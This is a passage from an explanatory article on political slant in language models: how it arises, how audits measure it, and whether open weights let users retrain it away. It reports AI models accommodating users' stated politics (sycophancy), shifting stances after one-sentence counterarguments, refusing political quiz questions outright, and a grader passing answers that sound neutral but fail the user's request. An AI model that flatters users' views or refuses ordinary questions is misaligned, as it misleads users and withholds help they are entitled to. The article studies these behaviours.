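# Political slant in language models and whether users can change it by modifying open weights

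## What is political slant in a language model, and what are open weights?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They learn from large collections of text and produce new text in response to what a person types. A model has a political slant if its answers systematically favour one party, ideology or government over others. American conservatives complain that the best-known chatbots lean left, Democrats worry that pressure from the Trump administration will push them right, and users of Chinese chatbots encounter the Chinese government's positions. Some developers release models with open weights, meaning that they publish the numbers produced by training so that anyone can download, run and retrain the model. Many people conclude that slant matters little, since those who dislike it can train it away or use something else.

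*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports some of the answers that the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues collected from language models on whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba favoured abolition, saying it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model, instructed to take a neutral stance, gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, and Google's Gemini refused to answer any of the questions, even after repeated requests, saying that an AI has no political beliefs.

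Only the Alibaba answer plainly takes a side, but a slant is a pattern of such answers across many questions. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) tested six models for the Washington Post. OpenAI's model gave exclusively left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Google's offered both sides in more than 90 percent.

A model that argues both sides or refuses to answer can still be slanted. Google's model also argued both sides of whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, and no other model in Schaul's test offered a case for conquest. Hall concedes that a neutral tone can favour the status quo. A refusal can serve a government that wants silence on a subject, so "national viewpoint" here covers both a slant towards a particular state's positions and a refusal to discuss what that state censors. A model can have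 both a party slant and a national viewpoint. DeepSeek's, for example, gave left-leaning answers to Schaul's American questions almost as often as OpenAI's.

### Slant and factual error

A slanted answer need not contain a single false sentence. The Alibaba model could have added a line on deterrence without correcting anything it had already written. OpenAI builds this into its own definition. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company counts five things as bias:

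- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's charged language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without good reason

A model can be slanted in any of these ways even if every fact it states is correct. It can also get a fact wrong, such as the date of an election, without necessarily favouring anybody. In Schaul's article, Hall says that a chatbot can simply answer a question about the speed of light, but that most political questions require values as well as facts.

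Measuring slant as distance from the midpoint between two parties works well for the death penalty and badly for climate change. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler describes asking chatbots in 2025 whether climate change is an urgent threat. ChatGPT and Gemini answered yes. Grok, xAI's chatbot, called it a serious threat but added that its immacy "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe", and set the findings of American science agencies against the claims of sceptics. Dessler considers those claims old denialist arguments that don't deserve another hearing. Someone measuring from the political midpoint could score Grok's answer as the balanced one, while someone measuring from the science will score it as the distorted one. Better measurement can't settle this disagreement,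 because it is about which reference point to use.

Developers and governments draw the line between factual and contested questions in different places. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls for several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. That rule handles climate change, where there is an empirical consensus, but someone still has to decide which other questions have one. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems report news, sorts questions into types such as factual, loaded and normative, and applies a different standard of neutrality to each. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, July 2025) directs federal agencies to buy only models that are both "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It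 also lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts of an ideology that it accuses of displacing truth. Social scientists study both as empirical questions, so the order itself takes a position on which questions are factual.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model could be both truthful and politically balanced. They studied reward models, which score candidate answers during training so that the main model learns to produce answers that score highly. They trained small reward models to score true statements higher than false ones, using everyday and scientific facts from which they had removed the little political content they found. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. The left-leaning statements scored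 higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

The breakdown by topic doesn't fit very well with the idea that the left is simply right more often. The left lean was strongest on labour unions, where no scientific consensus backs one party, and right-leaning statements did better on taxes and the death penalty. Stylistic differences between true and false statements seemed to explain the result for only one of the four datasets. Fulay and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

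### Four places where slant can enter

The earliest is pretraining, the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. That collection has leanings. The Brookings researchers point to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told Schaul that the data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic people. Developers have only rough control over what goes in. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, consider it effectively impossible at this scale to keep out everything a censor would object to.

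Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant and sets its manner and limits. The developer trains it on examples of instructions and good responses, then rewards the answers that human raters or other models prefer. This can also teach the model the raters' political leanings. Some developers also directly train how the model handles politics. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models on written traits, one of which is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that trying to give a model acceptable values inevitably pushes it to the left.

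A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's conversation. It leaves the weights unchanged but can still affect the model's answers considerably. Hall and his colleagues got answers that readers found less biased just by adding an instruction to be neutral. Anthropic reports that its system prompt changes Claude's political answers substantially but not reliably. It also lets customers who build their own products on Claude set other values. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these methods a company has used. In July 2025, Grok's answer to what most threatened Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response", and the next day a new version's answer was low birth rates. The Brookings researchers attribute Grok's changes mostly to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller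 dataset, but a change that fast could also have come from the system prompt.

Finally, companies add filters in the app around the model. Chinese rules require chatbot services to "uphold the core socialist values", and post-training is too unreliable to guarantee that. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues sent 80 sensitive queries, each in English and in both forms of written Chinese, to five Chinese services and watched the traffic between the company's servers and the user's browser. They found blocks on the user's question, on the model's answer and on the web search in between. The blocks on questions were very consistent, but those on answers were much less so and sometimes took effect only after most of the answer had reached the user's computer. Users could see this happen. Fortune (2025) described DeepSeek displaying paragraphs about human rights violations in Xinjiang and then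 replacing them with a stock message.

A person who downloads a model's weights gets whatever pretraining and post-training put into them, but not the company's filters, which are separate software on its servers, or the system prompt for its app. The new operator can write another system prompt or use none. Fine-tuning can alter what the earlier training put into the weights, to a degree that depends on the method and the data. The downloader can't change the text used in pretraining and can only train the model further.

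Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, described nearly the same layers in DeepSeek's R1 model in an interview on archive.tw (2025). Tang had downloaded R1 and never used the app, so Tang did not encounter the deletions that app users saw, but did find two other layers. On ordinary questions, R1 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, but certain keywords made it skip the reasoning and give an official line immediately. When it did reason, its answers often still showed the ideology of its training text. In another conversation on archive.tw, Tang said that the refusals were easy to remove and that the model sometimes recites official propaganda instead of refusing.

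Fortune likewise found censorship far less consistent on a user's own computer than in DeepSeek's hosted version. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hosted version's filter, because people at home were usually also running a different model. The full R1 was too large for a consumer laptop, so they ran a "distillation", a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

### Open and closed weights

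Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, define open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify. With closed weights, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and people reach the model through an app or a paid programming interface. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because few developers also publish their training data and code. Licences vary, although the Chinese companies have moved towards permissive ones that allow modification and resale. Once a developer publishes weights, it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

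As of late 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay of August 2026, puts the best of them about six months behind the best closed models and describes that gap as stable for several years. At the end of 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories above the best American open model on a popular leaderboard. Chinese models were also the base for 63 percent of the new derivative models (models made by fine-tuning another developer's open weights) that appeared in September 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

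The most capable models that anyone can retrain come from companies subject to Chinese censorship law. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which figure in most American complaints about political slant, are closed. A ChatGPT user who dislikes its politics can give it instructions but can't access its weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would make the default as neutral as possible and that the real solution was to let users personalise it.

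### The reassuring argument

The case for not worrying about slanted models consists of three claims, all of which Tang made in the 2025 interview: users can retrain a slanted model, enough of them or their suppliers will do so, and a slanted model would lose users anyway to an equally capable model with a different slant. The claims need different kinds of evidence, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

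The claim that users can retrain a model is a technical one, and Tang gave two examples. Perplexity, an American search company, had altered R1's weights to remove the censorship, and CyberAgent, a Japanese company, had trained R1 further on Japanese text. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with well over a hundred signatories including Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, says more generally that organisations can adapt open models to their own needs. *Open Questions On Open Weights* assumes that users can retrain models and also counts this as a danger, since a criminal can train a model to hack. Musk has sounded less sure. In February 2025 he complained that "woke" ideas were tough to remove even from Grok, where he had the whole company's resources, because the internet contains so many of them. The Brookings researchers think no one can eliminate political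 bias entirely. Tang, too, thought a model trained from scratch would be better than a repaired R1.

Few chatbot users will ever fine-tune a model, so the claim depends mostly on what suppliers do. Tang expected large companies to adopt Open-R1, a Hugging Face project to repeat R1's training without the censorship, but Fortune observed that most people worldwide would use the filtered version hosted in China. The figures on derivative models don't settle this, because they include all fine-tuning, whether or not it concerns politics. When the interviewer asked about people who only ever use the app, Tang pointed to free rivals they could switch to, an answer that bears on the third claim.

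According to the competition claim, users can avoid a slanted model by switching to a rival, which requires no retraining. Tang argued that most people would drift towards OpenAI's and Google's free models because these were at least as good as R1 and lacked its ideological bias, but acknowledged that users would face a trade-off if DeepSeek were clearly superior. The signatories of the open letter also say that open weights strengthen competition, though they are concerned with costs and innovation and don't mention slant. Hall is undecided. In *AI's Political Architecture* he writes that rival models with different politics could become a healthy, competitive source of informed views, or a media system controlled by billionaires. The Brookings researchers expect chatbots with opposing slants to polarise the public further.

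This disagreement is partly about what users want. The Brookings researchers cite work at Stanford suggesting that people tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. If so, a slanted model could keep a loyal audience. But Hall told Schaul that people in his study preferred neutral answers, even to ones that matched their own party.

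## Which way do chatbots lean, and how is it measured?

Most chatbots lean left on American and European political questions. Researchers measure this with audits, in which they ask a model set political questions and score the answers. Most audits find a lean in the same direction, but their estimates of its size vary widely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the furthest-left answers of 26 models on a popular political questionnaire, but it also got the best score of six models on Anthropic's test of even-handedness. Both results can be right, because the questionnaire measures which side a model takes when it has to pick one, while Anthropic's test measures whether the model helps both sides equally well.

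### Fixed questionnaires

The simplest audit is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. The best-known one, the Political Compass, has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two coordinates, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

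In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues gave 26 models available in late 2025 the Political Compass and two similar questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8Values. Each model took each questionnaire ten times. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 scored in the libertarian-left quadrant. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was also left of centre economically but slightly authoritarian. Each model gave much the same answers each time, and differences between models accounted for about 88 to 96 percent of the variation in scores on every axis.

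Questionnaires are cheap and repeatable, and anyone can compare their scores, but it's less clear what the scores measure. Sakhawat and colleagues found that the economic axes of the three questionnaires agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9. But the Political Compass's social axis had almost no correlation (0.03) with SapplyValues' measure of attitudes to authority, and a strong one (0.72) with its measure of cultural progressivism. A "libertarian" score therefore mostly reflects a model's answers about culture and is a poor measure of its position on state power. A single left-right score can also hide a mix of left-leaning and right-leaning positions. Grok 4 was the only one of the 26 models to the right of centre on SapplyValues' economic axis, but it was also the second most culturally progressive.

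Closed models were more culturally progressive than open-weight ones, averaging 4.5 against 2.6 on SapplyValues. The reported statistical significance is very high, but the calculation seems to treat repeated runs of the same model as separate observations, and the study had only 13 models of each kind. The two groups also overlap. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2 scored 5.1, while the smallest of OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 models scored 1.7. Sakhawat and colleagues think differences in post-training are a plausible cause, but closed developers reveal too little about their training for anyone to check.

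People rarely give chatbots political questionnaires, so the larger doubt is whether the answers predict anything else a model does. Sakhawat and colleagues also had the models rate the political bias of 1,063 news articles on a seven-point scale, and compared the ratings with those of media-monitoring organisations. The models rated articles slightly further left than the monitors did. They were bad at recognising extreme articles, correctly identifying 19 percent of those on the far left and 2 percent of those on the far right. A model's questionnaire scores did not significantly predict its errors. A sample of 26 models could easily miss a modest relationship, and one of the tests came fairly close to significance, but the study provides no good evidence that a model with left-wing questionnaire answers also misjudges the news.

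A questionnaire also can't measure the slant of a model that refuses to answer, as Gemini did in the Brookings researchers' quizzes. Brookings reports that most of the seven chatbots had guardrails against taking political positions, but that these were easy to get around except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Comparison with real voters and parties

The people who write a questionnaire decide where its centre is, so a model that scores left of zero on the Political Compass isn't necessarily to the left of the average voter. Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues avoided this problem in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) by comparing models with Americans' survey answers. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups, including Democrats and Republicans.

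For each question, the study compared the probability that the model assigned to each option with the share of a group that chose it. The distance between the two distributions is the amount of probability that would have to move to make them match, multiplied by how far along the scale it would have to move. A model that puts all its probability on "strongly agree" is therefore further from a group that strongly disagrees than from one that mildly agrees. Averaging the distances over all the questions shows which groups the model most resembles.

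Models that had only been pretrained gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models that OpenAI had also trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One of these models put more than 99 percent of its probability on approving of Joe Biden, making its answers far more uniform than those of actual Democrats. OpinionQA can show this kind of caricature, unlike a questionnaire score. But the models in the study are several generations old, the questions are American, and the method works best with access to a model's probabilities, which many companies no longer provide.

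Party positions can serve as the reference point instead. Before each major election, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that compares a voter's views with the official positions of the parties. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, put the 38 statements for the 2025 federal election to a handful of popular open-weight models. A model got a full point for giving the same answer as a party, half a point if one of them was neutral and the other wasn't, and nothing for the opposite answer. Exler and colleagues then divided the seats of an imaginary parliament among five parties in proportion to how well each matched the model, and took the average position of the seats:

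lean = Σ(position × seats) ÷ Σ(seats)

On this scale, Die Linke is at −1, on the left, the SPD at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the CDU/CSU at 0.5 and the far-right AfD at 1. An equal split among the parties gives zero. All the models scored left of centre, and the larger ones leaned further left. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) averaged −0.09, those with 32 billion averaged −0.14, and those larger still averaged −0.22. The actual parliament scored 0.37.

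The absolute numbers depend on the seating plan, which puts the Greens in the centre, so a model that agreed with the Greens on everything would not necessarily look left-wing. The size effect is harder to dismiss, but the sample is small and erratic answers could also explain it. A small model that answers erratically will match every party about equally and score near zero, whatever slant it learned in training. The figures of Sakhawat and colleagues give the finding mixed support. The smallest models in OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 families were the least left-wing on economics, but the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which were also among Exler's models, had nearly identical positions on the Political Compass.

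### Scoring written answers

Schaul's test for the Washington Post, published in June 2026, scored written answers. It used questions that researchers had designed to show how chatbots handle contentious issues, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Six models each answered 30 of them, and the Post labelled each answer as giving only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Post has published its code and supplementary analysis on GitHub.

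The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Arya's place in the middle of the table surprised people because Gab, a right-wing social network, markets it as conservative. But each model was asked only 30 questions, and Claude and Grok differ by a single answer. Grok gave the most right-leaning answers, including one on transgender rights that matched Musk's position. GPT-5.5 gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer, and it backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system.

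This is closer to what a user sees than a row of ticked boxes, but the Post's instructions made it less close than it could have been. They told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a 14-year-old, without using the first person or giving "the essay" a title. Two short sentences don't leave much room for a second side. A replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, first obtained similar results with the same instructions and then removed the restrictions in stages:

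| Condition | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step, which is the most debatable, kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed the question about conquering territory for resources, which is reasonable because most Republicans would also say no. But it also narrows the test from political questions in general to current disputes between the parties. GPT-5.5 had already fallen from 80 to 34 percent before any question was dropped, so the Post's headline figure reflects the Post's instructions at least as much as the model.

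Counting whether both sides appear can also make a model look too neutral. As a commenter on the replication pointed out, a model could mention both sides and still choose the left-wing policy every time. In the replication, two newer models rescored the answers to the remaining questions for any preference, with some manual checks. They rated 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers as leaning at least somewhat left, but only 21.1 percent as failing to give right-leaning arguments substantive consideration. For Claude, 29.5 percent of answers leaned at least somewhat left, and every answer gave right-leaning arguments substantive consideration. So GPT-5.5 still leans left in this test when it can write freely, mostly by favoring left-leaning positions and much less by leaving out right-leaning arguments.

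### Paired prompts and the companies' own scores

Anthropic's audit gives the model the same task from opposing political sides, such as a request about Democratic healthcare policy and a matching one about Republican policy. Another model then compares the two answers, so the audit doesn't need to classify arguments as left or right. A pair passes as even-handed if both answers are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score low. The grading model separately records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views.

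In November 2025, Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks that included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic considers the top four about equal. Even the highest-scoring models usually argued the case they had been given without mentioning the other side. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 percent of its answers.

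This kind of audit uses paired prompts, which are good at detecting when a chatbot writes a lively essay for one party's supporters and a grudging one for the other's. It doesn't require anyone to decide where the political centre is. But the even-handedness score doesn't show which side got the better answer, or what the model would say if simply asked whether to abolish the death penalty, although some of Anthropic's prompts do ask for the model's opinion. And where one side has much weaker evidence, equally strong answers may not be equally accurate.

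Anthropic acknowledges that its system prompt weakens the comparison between companies. The Claude models ran with this prompt, which includes instructions on political even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Gemini still ranked first, but because of the prompt, the gap between Claude and GPT-5 isn't purely a difference between the models.

The main grader was also a Claude model. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 percent of even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. The choice of grader affected Llama 4's score most. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. A grader that passes such answers will give some models a much better score.

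Anthropic's more recent scores are higher. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than its predecessor. In October 2026, before the US midterm elections, the company reported 99 percent for Opus 5.5 and the two smaller models in its family, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The material the site retrieved did not include the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result. The site ran 36 pairs of its own through the two smaller models, and a judge from another company passed between 34 and 36 of them. That is consistent with 99 percent, but also with the 94 or 95 percent of a year earlier. If the 99 percent is right, the test can barely measure further improvement.

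OpenAI scores answers one at a time against the five faults in its definition of bias. It wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, which range from an angry liberal question through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. One version of the immigration question refers to "racist border militarization" and another to a country "being invaded". A model grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is unbiased. In OpenAI's results from October 2025, its older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above zero. Bias appeared mostly in answers to emotionally charged prompts, and angry liberal questions increased it more than angry conservative ones did.

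OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This is far below Schaul's 80 percent, mostly because the two figures are percentages of different things, though Schaul also tested a later model. OpenAI counted every kind of reply, and few ChatGPT conversations involve slanted political questions. Schaul asked only political questions and allowed 30 words for each answer. The OpenAI figure is more relevant to how often an average user will encounter slant, but we can learn very little from it about how ChatGPT responds when someone does ask about abortion or taxes.

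Companies also train their models towards their own definitions of bias. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to train models as well as test them, and Anthropic rewards its models for traits very like those its audit measures. This isn't dishonest and may well make the models fairer, but a company's scores on its own test will tend to improve faster than its scores on an outsider's, which may measure something the company hasn't trained for. Anthropic warns that very different measures of bias might give quite different results.

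Its audit looks at one reply to one short prompt, for instance. Vetto, which publishes evaluations of AI models, tested neutrality over conversations of 26 to 30 messages, with another model playing the user. Grok 4.3 did best, meeting the standard in 72 percent of single runs, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 57 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 34 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by far the most balanced model in Schaul's test, came last of five with 30 percent. The most common failure was drifting under sustained pressure from the user, which a one-question audit can't detect.

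### Why do they lean left?

The cause matters to anyone who hopes to remove the lean, since pretraining is out of a downloader's reach.

Training text is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5 percent of the pretraining documents were politically engaged, and among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. A separate count, based on the known leanings of news outlets, also showed an imbalance toward the left.

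Ceron and colleagues then compared the pretraining text with the models' answers on eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare, using 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. Where the text favoured a policy more strongly, the model generally did too, with an average correlation of 0.88. But each correlation has only eight data points, and the result for Pythia wasn't statistically significant. The pretraining collections also resemble one another so closely (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model's answers would probably match text it had never seen almost as well as the text it was trained on. Testing whether the text shapes the answers would require changing its political balance and training the model again, which Ceron and colleagues leave to future work.

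Post-training seems to add to the lean. OLMo 3's post-training data contained proportionally less political content than its pretraining data, but that content was more lopsided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to one in the examples of instructions and responses, and by 4.5 to one in the data used to teach the model which answers people prefer. OLMo's views already leaned the same way after pretraining.

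The change was bigger in Llama 3. Sakhawat and colleagues compared its pretrained and post-trained versions, and the 70-billion-parameter model moved from roughly the economic centre (−0.5 on the Political Compass) to clearly left (−4.2). On SapplyValues it moved from culturally conservative to culturally progressive. The smaller model shifted in the same directions, though its economic score on the Political Compass hardly changed. These are only two models from one family, and pretrained models are difficult to question because they haven't learned to follow instructions. The study recorded whichever answer the model gave the highest probability, so a very slight preference counts as a definite opinion. Still, the two studies are reasonably consistent with each other if pretraining produces a weak and inconsistent lean and post-training makes it firmer.

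It's much less clear which part of post-training is responsible. One obvious possibility is that models pick up the politics of their human raters. The best evidence for this is the OpinionQA result, in which models trained on human feedback moved towards the views of liberal and well-educated people. Santurkar and colleagues noted that these groups resembled the workers OpenAI had hired as raters, but this doesn't show that the raters caused the shift. A proper test would train the same model with raters of different politics. The raters' politics can't be the whole explanation, because the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained to prefer true statements leaned left even though nobody had rated a political answer.

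*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* suggests several other causes in post-training. Developers train assistants to be agreeable and avoid harm, which Americans associate somewhat more with the left. Training against bigotry may also have a side effect. Racist abuse on the internet often appears alongside praise for Donald Trump and links to mainstream Republican sites, so a model that learns to avoid the abuse may also learn to avoid ordinary conservative positions. Developers, who mostly live in the San Francisco Bay Area, might not notice because the result looks moderate to them. These explanations are plausible, but the replication didn't test them. The bigotry explanation also doesn't easily explain why Llama 3's larger model moved a long way left on economics, where learning to avoid racist abuse shouldn't matter much.

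The same essay argues that part of the lean comes from the standard used to measure it. Models defer to expert consensus on subjects such as vaccines and tariffs, and the Republican Party has moved away from that consensus on some of them. A model that opposed tariffs would have sounded conservative fifteen years ago. Companies also serve the same model worldwide, and public healthcare is a left-wing cause in the United States but has conservative supporters in most other English-speaking countries. This probably explains some of the American results, but it can't explain all of them, because Exler and colleagues compared their models with German parties on German questions and still found that the models leaned left.

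## Does the slant hold when the wording or the user changes?

Rewording a question changes many individual answers, but most chatbots still lean left on average. Telling the chatbot something about yourself can change its answers much more. In one experiment, six models that normally gave Democratic answers to most partisan questions gave mostly Republican ones after the user claimed, in a single sentence, to be a conservative. A fixed lean and a habit of agreeing with the user are different faults, so correcting one may not affect the other.

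### Changing the wording

A model can answer a questionnaire the same way ten times and still answer differently when someone rewrites the instructions. To measure such effects, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave 300 versions of the Political Compass test to eight open-weight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The versions used 14 languages and varied the instructions, the order of the options, the letters or numbers labelling them, and whether a disclaimer came first.

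The larger models still scored libertarian-left on average. Switching the language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on an axis from −10 to 10, and changing the instructions or answer labels also had noticeable effects. Shifts of that size are too small to hide the lean of a model like the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, whose economic score averaged −2.7. But an audit with only one set of instructions can't reliably rank two models that score half a point apart.

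The Political Compass website doesn't publish its scoring formula, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it. They filled in the questionnaire at random 372 times, recorded the coordinates the website returned, and worked out how much each answer contributed. Their formula then predicted the results of 50 questionnaires they had held back, with a typical error of about 0.003 points. Of the 62 statements, 18 affect only the economic score and 43 affect only the social score. The remaining one, about whether free markets need restrictions on monopolies, affects neither.

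Every statement that counts towards a score has two options that shift it one way and two that shift it the other. These shifts balance over the whole questionnaire, so random answers land, on average, exactly at the centre. A model that always picks the first option would land more than four points from the centre on the social axis because of the order alone. The researchers corrected for this by reversing the options and their labels and averaging the results from both orders, which moves that model's score to the centre. After the correction, a model that agrees with every statement can still score away from the centre, but one that guesses or follows the layout of the options looks perfectly moderate.

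The smallest Gemma model seems to be a case of this. It scored near the centre, but it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 79 percent of the economic statements, which a moderate wouldn't do. Half of its answers pointed left and half right, as they would if it were guessing. In the largest Gemma, 71 percent of economic answers pointed left, and the share rose steadily with size in both families. This makes it more likely that erratic answers from small models partly explain the German finding by Exler and colleagues that larger models lean further left. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they used a different questionnaire and mostly different models.

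When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma to answer as a centrist, it expressed much the same positions more mildly. The share of strong answers to economic statements fell from 61 to 21 percent, but the share that pointed left fell only from 71 to 64 percent. An audit would therefore find much more improvement if it scored strength of opinion than if it counted which side the model took.

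Some wordings just make a model more agreeable. One version of the prompt told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote out their answers in English before choosing an option, this version raised their agreement with a statement about racial superiority by 1.3 steps on a four-step scale. It also raised their agreement with astrology by 1.2 steps, so the first increase doesn't by itself show a hidden right-wing view.

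Debevc's averages can't show how often a model reverses itself on a particular issue. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) by asking nine models about 24 issues, mostly outside American politics, such as Kashmir, Crimea and the causes of the Arab Spring. They established each model's usual stance with three versions of a direct question, then tried four changes: adding an argument for the opposite side, adding arguments for both sides, turning the question around, and translating it into a local language.

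In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance stayed the same through every change that Alali and colleagues tried. They call this substantial consistency, but 45 percent of the stances changed at least once. The models differed greatly. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues, and the small Mistral model on 19. For the seven models that could answer translated questions, translation was the most effective way to change a stance. Arguing for the opposite side was almost as effective, even though the arguments were usually no longer than a sentence. For example, GPT-5 said that the desire for democracy was the main cause of the Arab Spring, but said it wasn't after a brief counterargument.

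The 45 percent figure is not an error rate. Changing an answer in response to an argument can be reasonable, though one sentence may be too weak an argument to justify it. Some of the reversed questions also aren't opposites. One pair asks whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, and answering yes to both is coherent. On the other hand, the stable stances include easy ones, such as support for equal rights for women, where only the Mistral model's stance ever changed. A different list of issues could have produced a much higher or lower figure.

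### Changing the user

Accommodation is a shift in a model's answers towards the views the user seems to hold. AI researchers usually call it sycophancy, a term that also covers flattery and agreement on non-political subjects. The usual explanation is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so post-training rewards agreement. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes an early large test. Researchers put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day during the 2024 presidential campaign, and found that statements such as "I am a Democrat" changed the answers to varying degrees.

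In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, using the Political Compass and two sets of questions from Pew surveys. For most of the Pew questions, they had the real answers of Democrats and Republicans, so they could measure which party each model's answers were closer to, using the same distance measure as Santurkar and colleagues. They then repeated the 500 questions that most divided the parties, changing only what the user said beforehand.

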